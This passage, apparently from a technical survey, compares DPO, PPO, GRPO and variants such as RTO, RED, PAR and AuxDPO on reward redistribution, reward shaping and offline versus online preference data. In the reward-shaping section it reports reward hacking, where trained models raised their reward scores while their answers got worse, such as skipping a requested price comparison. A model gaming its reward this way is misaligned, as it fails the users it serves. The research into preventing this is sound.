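$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

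plus the score of an ordinary reward model at the last token. The second term is the usual KL charge. In the main experiments, $\beta_1$ was 0.05 and $\beta_2$ was 0.01.

RTO changes a response's total reward as well as how that reward is spread over tokens. The formula for the best policy divides the total by $\beta_2$, which leaves the DPO model's log ratio multiplied by five. Without the reward model's score, RTO would therefore aim for a policy five times as far from the reference as the DPO model is, measured in log-probability before normalising.

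Two other versions keep RTO's total reward and change only which tokens receive it. Semi-RTO gives the accumulated token rewards at the end of each sentence, and DDPO gives them at the end of the response. A third version, RS-PPO, gives the DPO rewards at each token and subtracts their sum at the last token. The response's total reward is then the reward model's score, so the DPO rewards act purely as potential-based shaping.

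The experiments used Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None during training | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO | Reward model's score at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | The score at the end, plus DPO rewards at each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
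| Semi-RTO | RTO's total, with DPO rewards at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | RTO's total, all at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | DPO rewards at each token, with their sum subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the reward over tokens, because PPO used a reward model and critic with 8 billion parameters while RTO's had only 1 billion. Comparing RTO with DDPO is a fairer test because both give a response the same total reward. RTO, which spreads that reward over tokens, scored 5.9 points higher than DDPO on one benchmark and 7.2 on the other, and Semi-RTO scored between them on both.

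Comparing RTO with RS-PPO helps explain the gain. The two differ only in the response's total reward, and RS-PPO scored 0.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.1 lower on Arena-Hard. So removing the DPO reward from the total made little difference as long as the token rewards stayed in place. The paper concludes that the DPO reward works mainly as shaping. A run with the same small reward model and critic but no DPO rewards would show how much the shaping in RS-PPO adds, but the paper doesn't include one.

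RS-PPO in effect adds 0.05 times the DPO model's log ratio for the text so far to the critic's estimate. This addition could help a lot in RTO's setup, where a 1-billion-parameter critic judged text from an 8-billion-parameter policy. If the critic had learned the true values by the end of training, it would no longer have needed the addition, though PPO might still have done worse early on without it. The results don't show how much of the gain would remain with a larger critic.

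RTO also matched PPO's performance with about one eighth of the data, and it kept improving as the dataset grew, while PPO levelled off early. This fits the mechanism, since a critic trained on few responses is likely to be inaccurate.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument for token rewards. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens, each response has $H$ tokens, and the reward is the log-probability that a strong model assigns to the text. Finding the best response takes $A^H$ samples with whole-response rewards, but at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ with token rewards, where $\xi$ decreases as the strong model assigns more probability to its most likely response. For example, if $A = 2$, $H = 3$ and $\xi = 1$, this is 8 samples with whole-response rewards and at most 4 with token rewards.

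The saving arises because this reward is a log-probability, which is never positive. A response that starts badly therefore can't recover, and the learner can rule out every other response with the same opening. An arbitrary redistribution of the reward wouldn't allow this. The proof also assumes that a learner with whole-response rewards can infer nothing about one response from another. Neural networks do generalise between responses, so the real gap should be much smaller than the one in the theorem.

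A second experiment, in which Pythia 2.8B summarised Reddit posts, also favoured dense rewards. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to DDPO's in 67% of 100 comparisons, and to PPO's equally often. But PPO's summaries lost 41% to 59% to those the model wrote before reinforcement learning. Since PPO made the model worse here, it is a poor baseline, and the comparison with DDPO is again more informative.

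### Redistributing a reward model's score

Li and colleagues' method, RED, rewards each token with the change in the reward model's score and needs no DPO model. They tested it on question answering with LLaMA-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. RED raised the reward model's average score above plain PPO's for all three models, and GPT-4 also rated it higher. GPT-4's ratings matter more, since the reward model's score is close to what training was maximising.

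It's less obvious why RED should add much. PPO often starts with a critic copied from the reward model, which *DPO Meets PPO* calls standard practice. This critic initially outputs the reward model's score for the text so far, so $\delta_t$ in plain PPO, ignoring the KL penalty, is already the change in score that RED would give as a reward. If a run combines RED with this critic, each change before the last token counts twice until the critic adapts. RED should help more when the critic starts from scratch.

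Scores for partial responses can also be misleading, since reward models are trained to score only complete ones. RED would reward the tokens where the score rose, whether or not they improved the response. Later training of the critic can correct for this, but it would be undoing an error that RED introduced.

Li and colleagues also applied RED to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method without a critic that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The gains were smaller than with PPO, and they suggest this is because RLOO depends heavily on the quality and diversity of its samples. A simpler explanation is that RLOO in its usual form uses only the response's total reward. Redistribution changes that total by at most a constant for each prompt, which cancels in the comparison.

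In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed another way to divide the final score among tokens. They weight each token by the reward model's attention values, which measure how much the token contributes to the network's internal representation of the text. This method did worse than plain PPO in the question-answering tests by Li and colleagues, who suggest that attention doesn't capture what the reward model rewards.

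PPO's algorithm suggests that spreading the reward also gives late tokens too little credit. An early token's share is a fraction of the final score, so it depends on tokens the model hasn't written yet. But when PPO calculates a token's advantage, it counts only the rewards from that token onwards. A late token that improves the whole response therefore gets no credit for the extra reward on earlier tokens.

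Suppose a two-token answer earns 1 point if its second token is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the method gives half the reward to each token. The reference policy chooses right and wrong equally often, and $\beta = 0.5$. The best policy chooses the right token 88% of the time, and redistribution doesn't change that. But PPO credits the second token with only half a point, so it settles at 73%. RED avoids this problem because each reward depends only on the text up to that token.

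### A test with the exact value function

Wong and Campajola (2026) tested a perfect potential in a simulated market in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*. They trained PPO to act as a broker in a trading game whose best strategy is known exactly, and used the optimal value of each state as the potential. With this shaping, the expected reward at each step is a penalty for the squared distance between the broker's trading speed and the best speed.

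The study compared five pairs of runs with and without shaping, using the same initial weights and market paths within each pair. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs. Unshaped runs fell about 6 or 7 short of the best payoff. The interval includes effects large enough to close that gap or nearly double it, so the result is inconclusive and does not show that shaping has no effect. The experiment could detect large effects, though, since multiplying every reward by 100 lowered the payoff in all five runs, by 29 on average.

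Wong and Campajola compared pairs of nearby actions in the same state and found that the critic's ranking agreed with simulated outcomes only 51.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The critic had room for improvement, but even a perfect potential didn't produce a reliable gain. One reason may be that the potential measures what the best policy would earn from a state, while PPO's critic has to estimate what the current policy would earn. When the current policy is far from the best one, the critic still has a lot to learn.

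Shaping also raised the standard deviation of the reward at each step by about 75%. The potential depends on the next state, which includes random market movements, whereas text generation has no outside randomness of this kind. The game also differs from ordinary PPO for language models in that the broker's original reward already came at every step. The study therefore tests whether better placement helps, not whether a dense reward beats one given at the end. It also used small networks, and its actions were trading speeds, which are very different from words.

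### Dense rewards without a critic

GRPO has no critic to identify the decisive step in a response. This should make dense rewards more useful, but recent evidence on their value is mixed at best. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods that reward reasoning steps (PRIME, StepGRPO, PROGRS and ProcessThinker) within one GRPO training setup. None outperformed the paper's own method, which rewards only the final answer but adds new versions of hard questions, with past attempts included in the prompt.

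That comparison tests methods that change the objective. Such methods typically add step scores to the outcome reward, which can change how responses rank. The method they are compared with uses a 27-billion-parameter teacher to help write the prompts. The comparison shows that a dense reward wasn't the best way to improve these models, but it provides little evidence about redistributing a reward over tokens.

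Singh, Chen and colleagues (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, 2026) come closer to isolating credit assignment. They train small models on mathematics problems and cut each attempted solution at five points. From each cut, the model writes up to four continuations, and the share that reach the right answer estimates the value of the solution so far. Each segment gets extra credit equal to the change in estimated value from its start to its end. These changes add up to the final outcome minus the value of the prompt, so they favour the same solutions as the outcome does.

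Singh and colleagues found that the credit was informative. They compared the part of each update that couldn't come from reweighting whole solutions with a separate estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. The average cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. It fell to −0.01 when they shuffled the credits within each solution, so their placement mattered.

A reward based on the log ratio of the policy to the reference policy also scored −0.01. This reward resembles RTO's, but the test used mathematics problems and not a DPO model trained on general preferences, so it doesn't contradict RTO's results. The score shows that a log ratio can vary from token to token without identifying the tokens that matter.

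With the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 1.5 percentage points of accuracy from the extra credit. But the continuations took up 91% of the generated tokens, so on a fixed token budget plain GRPO made 584 updates and the dense version only 50. The table gives the difference in accuracy from plain GRPO, in percentage points. It includes a less compute-intensive alternative, in which a learned critic predicts the values from the model's internal representations.

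| Source of credit | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, credit for each segment's change in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned critic, prediction subtracted from the final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Those comparisons stop when the faster method has used up its token budget, which can be early in training. In another study, Singh and colleagues gave four dense methods as much training time as plain GRPO needed to use its whole budget, and none scored higher than GRPO. The version with four continuations trailed by 3.3 points. The version with one continuation trailed by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

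Accurate credit can even damage training if it gets too much weight. In a separate series of runs, Singh and colleagues added the credits with a weight of 5, and the model ended 12.4 points below plain GRPO after the same number of updates. The credits pointed in the right direction throughout, but the policy drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as in runs with a low weight, which suggests it was over-optimising the dense reward.

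These results don't rule out gains for PPO. They include the compute used to generate continuations, whereas RED reuses a score that the reward model can produce at every token, and RTO needs one extra DPO run. Singh and colleagues also report that VinePPO, an earlier method based on sampled continuations, reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. The VinePPO experiments used a different training recipe and models already trained on the task, and they compared VinePPO with PPO's learned critic.

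Singh and colleagues' experiments also used short responses, at most 768 tokens. Because GRPO credits all tokens equally, a single decisive step makes up a smaller share of the update in a longer solution. Dense credit might therefore help more when solutions are long, but sampling continuations would also take more compute.

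## Whether reward sizes carry information that rankings lose

Spreading a reward over tokens can at best help PPO reach the same policy sooner. Changing the size of a reward alters which policy is best, but hard labels don't record the change, as the mathematics example showed. How much DPO loses depends on what the sizes mean. A three-point lead may mean that one response is far better, or only that the reward model is unreliable for that kind of text.

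### Policies that can't fit every pair

DPO can recover reward sizes if it has a fully flexible policy and unlimited votes from judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) study what happens when these conditions fail. They compare DPO with two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on comparisons and then optimises the policy against it, usually with PPO. They attribute the difference between the final policies to two gaps. The "explicit representation gap" remains even with unlimited data, because a network may be unable to represent the true reward or the best policy. The "implicit representation gap" comes from having too few comparisons.

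Their example of the explicit gap has three possible responses. Responses 1 and 2 each earn a reward of $r$, and response 3 earns nothing. The reference policy picks each a third of the time. The policy in training is so restricted that only one number, $v$, affects its probabilities:

$$\pi(1),\ \pi(2),\ \pi(3)\ \propto\ e^{v},\ e^{-v},\ 1.$$

To make response 3 rare, this policy has to give up either response 1 or response 2. Suppose DPO receives the exact probability of each preference. Raising $v$ improves the fit for response 1 against response 3 and worsens it for response 2 against response 3. The terms containing $r$ cancel, and the loss becomes

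$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(2\beta v)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-2\beta v)-\log\sigma(\beta v)-\log\sigma(-\beta v).$$

This is lowest at $v=0$, so DPO leaves the policy uniform whether $r$ is 0.1 or 100.

RLHF maximises expected reward and doesn't have to fit every pair. For this policy, the uniform distribution is optimal under the KL-regularised objective only while $r$ is at most $3\beta$. Above that, concentrating probability on one of the good responses is better. At $r=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best policy gives one good response a probability of about 99.2% and the bad response 0.8%. The size of the reward determines whether favouring one good response over the others is worthwhile, and DPO can't use that information.

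Hard labels don't cause this failure, because DPO had the exact win rates. Regression on the true reward gaps, one of the modified losses described earlier, would also give $v=0$. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail in the same way, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble RLHF's.

The result reverses if the reward model has this restriction and the policy doesn't. The reward model then learns the same score for all three responses, so RLHF leaves the policy uniform, while DPO finds the true optimum. The table gives the general result for unlimited data.

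| | Reward model can represent the reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

A team that calculates its reward from a formula needs no reward model, so the right-hand column doesn't apply. For such a team, a restricted policy can only favour reinforcement learning, provided the optimiser finds the best policy available.

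Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They restricted the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. As predicted, RLHF did better than DPO when the policy was restricted, and DPO did better when the reward model was restricted. But the models are tiny by current standards, and freezing layers is an artificial way to limit a network.

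In a further test with no restrictions, Shi and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 or 4 and compared RLHF with online DPO. RLHF's advantage grew with the scale. In their analysis, online DPO's update approximates RLHF's, but the bound on the approximation error grows with the rewards because the logistic function flattens for large inputs.

### Recovering sizes from few comparisons

The implicit gap is a difference in how many comparisons each method needs. When a dataset contains only winners and losers, both methods have to infer the reward sizes from how often responses win. Shi and colleagues argue that this is harder for DPO. A reward may depend on a few features, such as whether the figures in a summary are correct. *From r to Q* showed that DPO's token log ratios also have to include the change in optimal value. That change depends on everything the reference policy might write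 next, so DPO can require a complicated policy even when the reward is simple.

They prove this for a task with two tokens, in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, whereas the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order $d/n$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, ignoring constants, these are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$.

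The theorem, however, establishes an advantage only for a reward-model estimator that cannot be run at scale, because its faster rate requires a search for the best small set of features. The guarantee for a practical estimator is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO's lower bound applies only once there are roughly $d^2$ comparisons, and by then the practical estimator's guarantee is no better than $d/n$.

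The experiments support the claim for ordinary reward models. Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once to predict which answer was better and once to predict which was safer. The explicit reward model did better than the implicit one as the data became scarcer. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' chat results, although they found no difference on held-out mathematics.

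### How the choice of pairs can reverse a ranking

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* criticises the three-response example for relying on a symmetrical reward, and shows that DPO can make the policy worse than it was at the start. The policy has the same formula as before, with one adjustable number, but the rewards are now 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best.

With unlimited data, DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true one, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. The weights matter only if the policy can't represent the true reward exactly, in which case they determine which pairs DPO fits well and which it fits poorly.

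Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 is one point better, so DPO sets $\beta v$ to about 1. This raises the probability of response 1, but the restricted policy can do that only by lowering the probability of response 2. At $\beta=5$, the results are:

| Comparisons in the dataset | $v$ | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
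|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Nearly all between 1 and 3 | 0.20 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 1.94 |
| Nearly all between 1 and 2 | −0.10 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 2.03 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.09 | 31% | 36% | 33% | 2.03 |
| Best policy of this form | −0.11 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 2.04 |

In the second row, the policy prefers response 1 to response 2 and earns less reward than it did before training, although every preference probability in the data is correct. Adding the reward sizes wouldn't prevent this. Regression on the true gaps would also set $\beta v$ to about 1, because the gap between responses 1 and 3 is one point. A dataset can therefore record every reward size correctly and still produce the wrong ranking if the policy is too limited and the pairs are badly chosen. The failure in this example requires a severe imbalance in how often each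 pair appears, and with equal numbers of each pair DPO comes close to the best policy.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the dataset an extra adjustable number, $\delta$, which the trainer discards after training. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h+\delta_w-\delta_l\big),$$

where $h$ is the winner's log ratio minus the loser's, as before. The $\delta$ values absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. Without a constraint they could absorb everything, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty, averaged over the $2n$ responses in $n$ pairs:

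$$\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n}\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)\Big\|^2.$$

The penalty is zero when adding $\delta$ to the true reward wouldn't change the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy. In the example, this means $\delta_1=\delta_2$, while $\delta_3$ can take any value. The loss can then fit all three preference probabilities exactly, with $v=-0.1$ and $\delta_1-\delta_3=1.5$. This solution is nearly the best policy, and any mixture that includes at least two of the three pairs gives the same solution.

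AuxDPO also did well on language models. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

The theory probably does not explain these gains. It assumes far more possible responses than model parameters, so that many non-zero choices of $\delta$ satisfy the constraint, but a real dataset has far fewer responses than the model has parameters. The gradients in the penalty are then usually linearly independent, so the penalty is zero only if every $\delta$ is zero, which is plain DPO. Any benefit over DPO must therefore come from $\delta$ values that violate the constraint somewhat. The benchmarks also measure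 correct answers, not whether the policy reached the balance that a known reward implies.

### Limiting a learned reward

According to the theory, training should recover the true reward as accurately as possible. A reward model's score only estimates this reward, and Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that PPO often does better when the trainer limits how much the largest scores count.

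Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with one or more responses to the same prompt from the reference policy. If $r$ is the reward model's score and $r_{\text{ref}}^m$ the score of the $m$-th reference response, PPO receives

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref}}^m\big).$$

This reward is the reward model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the new response beats a reference response, so it is a kind of soft label. With one reference response, increasing the new response's score lead from 0 to 1 point adds 0.23 to the reward, while increasing it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

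Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other transformations by training Gemma 2 2B with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the table, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $r_{85}$ is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference scores. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the length-corrected win rate (%) against the model before PPO, and MT-Bench is out of 10. DeepSeek-V3 scored both benchmarks.

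| Transformation | Reward given to PPO | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Effect on hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | None | 50.0 | 4.56 | |
| None | $r$ | 0.1 | 1.93 | |
| Standardising | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03 | 1.51 | None |
| Clipping | $r$, limited to $\mu\pm s$ | 0.0 | 1.26 | Ties beyond the limits |
| Min-max | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 67.0 | 4.88 | None |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{85})$ | 47.6 | 4.82 | None |
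| PAR | Formula above | 70.8 | 5.06 | None |

The last column follows from the formulas. Every transformation except clipping gives a higher reward to the higher-scoring response, provided that both responses to a prompt use the same statistics and reference responses. Hard labels made from these rewards would therefore be identical, and offline DPO would train the same model. Clipping never reverses a pair, but it makes two responses equal if both lie above the upper limit or both lie below the lower one, so the pair would have to be dropped or the tie broken. With PPO, the same changes moved the win rate from almost zero to 71%.

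The low scores come from severe reward hacking. Without shaping, the reward model's score kept rising while the quality of the responses fell. When asked to compare the prices of Caribbean and Las Vegas holidays, one trained model described Caribbean beaches at length and never made the comparison. The benchmarks tested models after a full pass through the data, so the results include the damage from training too long. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly makes a good checkpoint easier to find, because the model stays good for longer.

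Fu and colleagues give two reasons for bounding the reward. The first is that the critic, which is trained with squared error, can become unstable when rewards are large and variable. They support this with a theorem that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but with their discount of 0.999 that limit is one million, which is too loose to explain much. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound, because a final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, leaving aside the KL penalties.

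The second reason is that the reward model's highest scores are less informative. Fu and colleagues compared the model's predicted probability that a response beats the reference with DeepSeek-V3's judgments. The two matched fairly well up to about 0.8, but above that, higher predictions were a poor guide to quality. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points over the reference, so larger leads were mostly noise on this dataset. PAR reduces their influence on the policy without changing the order of the responses.

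Centring matters because the sigmoid is steepest at zero. At the start of training, the policy's responses resemble the reference policy's, so $r-r_{\text{ref}}$ is near zero and small improvements change the reward most. Without the subtraction, the scores might start on a flat part of the curve. Versions with centring had consistently higher win rates, and one reference response worked about as well as ten.

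Some of the difference between these transformations may come from the strength of the KL penalty. Standardising and min-max scaling are both linear, so with fixed statistics their outputs differ only by a constant and a scale factor. If the highest and lowest scores are eight standard deviations apart, the gaps between min-max rewards are one eighth as large as those between standardised rewards, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by eight. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of PPO without shaping. Their benchmark comparison used 0.005 throughout, so it doesn't show how much PAR adds to a well-chosen penalty.

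### DPO against shaped and unshaped rewards

Fu and colleagues also trained four models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chat responses, and included DPO for comparison. They did not apply reward shaping to DPO because it trains without an explicit reward.

With PPO, the unshaped reward eventually ruined or degraded three of the four models, while PAR kept them stable. On Gemma 2 2B, PPO with PAR beat DPO. How GRPO compared with DPO varied by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO reached a win rate of 0.74, while GRPO with PAR ended at about 0.62 and GRPO with the unshaped reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52. DPO also finished ahead of GRPO on Gemma 2 9B, but slightly behind it on Gemma 2 2B. On Qwen3 4B, GRPO scored 0.84 without shaping and 0.81 with PAR, compared with about 0.77 for DPO.

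These results suggest that DPO often lost little by ignoring the sizes of learned scores, and that it avoided some of the harm those sizes caused. But they don't isolate the effect of size, because DPO learned directly from the human choices, while the other methods learned from a reward model trained on those choices and inherited its mistakes. Some of the methods also used different learning rates. Fu and colleagues tested only chat, where there is no exact score for the reward model to approximate.

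PAR made less difference with GRPO than with PPO or A2C, an older algorithm that also uses a critic but doesn't clip the policy update. On Gemma 2 2B, A2C reached a final win rate of 0.40 without shaping and about 0.74 with PAR. GRPO has no critic to destabilise, and it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any linear rescaling, so standardising and min-max scaling would have almost no effect on it. A curved transformation such as PAR can still change the relative gaps between the rewards in a group.

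### Ranks and exact scores

The evidence is different when the score is accurate. In *DocPO*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to transcribe images of text, tables and formulas. Each transcription receives a reward, $M$, between 0 and 1. For text and tables, $M$ is higher when the output needs fewer edits to match the correct transcription. For formulas, the scoring also uses a language model to check whether two notations mean the same thing.

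Once the model was fairly good, most of its attempts scored close to 1, and Wang and colleagues wanted to make the small remaining differences count for more. They raised $M$ to a power $\gamma$, which starts at 1 and grows towards 9 as training proceeds (this $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the discount). The order of the attempts stays the same. In one comparison on about 80,000 samples, they tested this method against three other ways of shaping the reward:

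| Reward | Formula | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank within the group | $(G-\text{rank})/(G-1)$, for a group of $G$ attempts | 88.32 |
| Margin above 0.8 | $\max(0,\,M-0.8)/0.2$ | 90.53 |
| Sigmoid centred on 0.8 | $\sigma(k(M-0.8))$ | 91.05 |
| Growing power | $M^{\gamma}$ | 92.18 |

The rank reward, the only one that ignores the sizes of the differences in $M$, came last by more than two points. To illustrate the information it loses, the table gives the advantages that GRPO would assign to four attempts with invented scores.

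| Score $M$ | Advantage from $M$ | Advantage from rank | Advantage from $M^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.97 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | −1.72 | −1.34 | −1.71 |

With ranks, GRPO makes the third attempt less likely, although it is almost as good as the best one. The power widens the gaps between the top three but still treats all of them as good. Wang and colleagues point out that their theory covers only the rewards before normalisation, so it doesn't guarantee that the power increases the final advantages. For tables, fixed powers of 2, 4 and 8 improved the score by only 0.2 to 0.6 points over the unshaped reward, compared with 1.3 points for the growing power.

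DocPO's rank reward is only an analogue of DPO, because DocPO trains online on groups of eight attempts with no KL penalty. But if there are no ties, $(G-\text{rank})/(G-1)$ is the share of the other attempts that a response beats, which is the sample version of the score that Guo and colleagues found in the DPO loss, apart from a constant.

The 80,000-sample comparison has no run with the unshaped score, so it doesn't show whether ranks did worse than no shaping, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs. Still, the experiment suggests that discarding reward sizes loses useful information when the sizes come from an exact measurement.

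### When one point means different things

Even accurate rewards can skew training if their scale changes from prompt to prompt. If one instruction has rewards from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, an algorithm that uses the raw rewards will learn mostly from the first, even if success on the second matters just as much. Hard preference labels remove this difference because DPO starts with the same weight for every pair.

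In an April 2026 study of planners that follow instructions, DPO reached a success rate of 0.21 and GRPO 0.18. The researchers attributed the difference to reward scales that varied between instructions. The gap is small, and the explanation doesn't fit standard GRPO very well, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels differences in scale between prompts. The scales could explain the result only if the study left out this division or the rewards also differed in shape.

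Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also discard useful information. If the rewards for attempts at one prompt are nearly equal and those at another differ greatly, GRPO gives both groups advantages of similar size. A team that knows the second prompt matters more would have to skip this division or add a weight. In this respect GRPO lies between PPO, which keeps differences in scale between prompts, and DPO on hard labels, which also loses the size of differences within a prompt.

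Reward sizes are therefore worth keeping if a one-point difference means the same thing throughout the range and across prompts. A team can check for consistency across the range as Fu and colleagues did, by comparing score differences with independent judges' verdicts, and can repeat the check for separate groups of prompts. Where large differences don't predict the verdicts, hard labels or a bounded reward are safer.

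Some sizes within one reward may pass this test while others fail. In the financial summaries, the team deliberately chose the two-point penalty for a false figure, so its size is part of the task. But the clarity score may come from a reward model whose points have no fixed meaning. Hard labels would discard both sizes, and applying PAR to the total would compress both. The team could instead bound the clarity score before subtracting the full penalty.

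## Whether the gap comes from the loss or from the fixed data

PPO and offline DPO differ in how they use a reward and in whether the policy generates new responses during training. When PPO does better, either difference could be the cause. If it is the fixed data, a team can keep DPO's simple loss and refresh the preference pairs, but this won't be enough if the loss is the cause.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

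A reward can affect training only through the responses it scores. Suppose one of the financial summaries is accurate and another contains a false figure. The inaccurate one is preferred only if its clarity score is higher by more than the penalty for the false figure. Raising that penalty from one point to two therefore flips the label of every pair in which the inaccurate summary is between one and two points clearer. A stored dataset may contain no such pairs. But if training makes the model write clearer and less careful summaries, fresh samples will contain many such pairs, and even hard labels will then reflect the larger penalty.

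Fresh data can thus make DPO sensitive to some of the magnitudes in a designer's reward formula, because an edit that rescales the reward on stored responses without reordering them may still reorder new ones. But a change that keeps the order of all possible responses, such as doubling every reward or moving reward between tokens, has no effect on online DPO either.

A fixed dataset also leaves the policy unconstrained on responses that the dataset doesn't contain. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three responses. The reference policy chooses responses 1 and 2 half the time each and never chooses response 3. The dataset contains only one pair, in which response 1 is preferred to response 2. A policy that gives response 1 a probability of 10%, response 2 a probability of 0% and response 3 a probability of 90% minimises the DPO loss. The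 KL-regularised objective rules this policy out, because any probability on response 3 makes the KL penalty infinite.

In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the data. The learned reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO sampled them during training, so the KL penalty applied to them and kept their probability low.

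### Dialogue and code in 2024

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on real tasks, using Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Code Llama 34B for programming. They included iterative DPO, which generates and labels new responses between rounds of training.

| Task and measure | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (HH-RLHF), score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
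| Safety (SafeRLHF), safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety (SafeRLHF), helpfulness relative to a released model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems (APPS), solved within five attempts | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Programming contests (CodeContests), solved with ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On chat, refreshing the data closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. On SafeRLHF, it closed the gap in safety but not in helpfulness. In the SafeRLHF labels, the more helpful response won if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one won. The choice of pairs also had a large effect. In one series of runs, dropping the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised offline DPO's helpfulness from −1.62 to 2.46 and its share of safe responses from 71.8% to 80.8%.

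The programming results don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the training data had a flaw. Iterative DPO made the model worse on APPS even though the labels were nearly perfect (the reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise), which seems to suggest a problem with the loss. But when none of the model's five programs passed, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the winner. Offline DPO on CodeContests took both winners and losers from the dataset. Many of the winners were therefore programs the policy was unlikely to write.

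PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning. Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages, used large batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. Without these changes, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than iterative DPO.

Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the same year. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Changing the dataset mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. That range reflects the quality of the pairs and does not measure the effect of their age.

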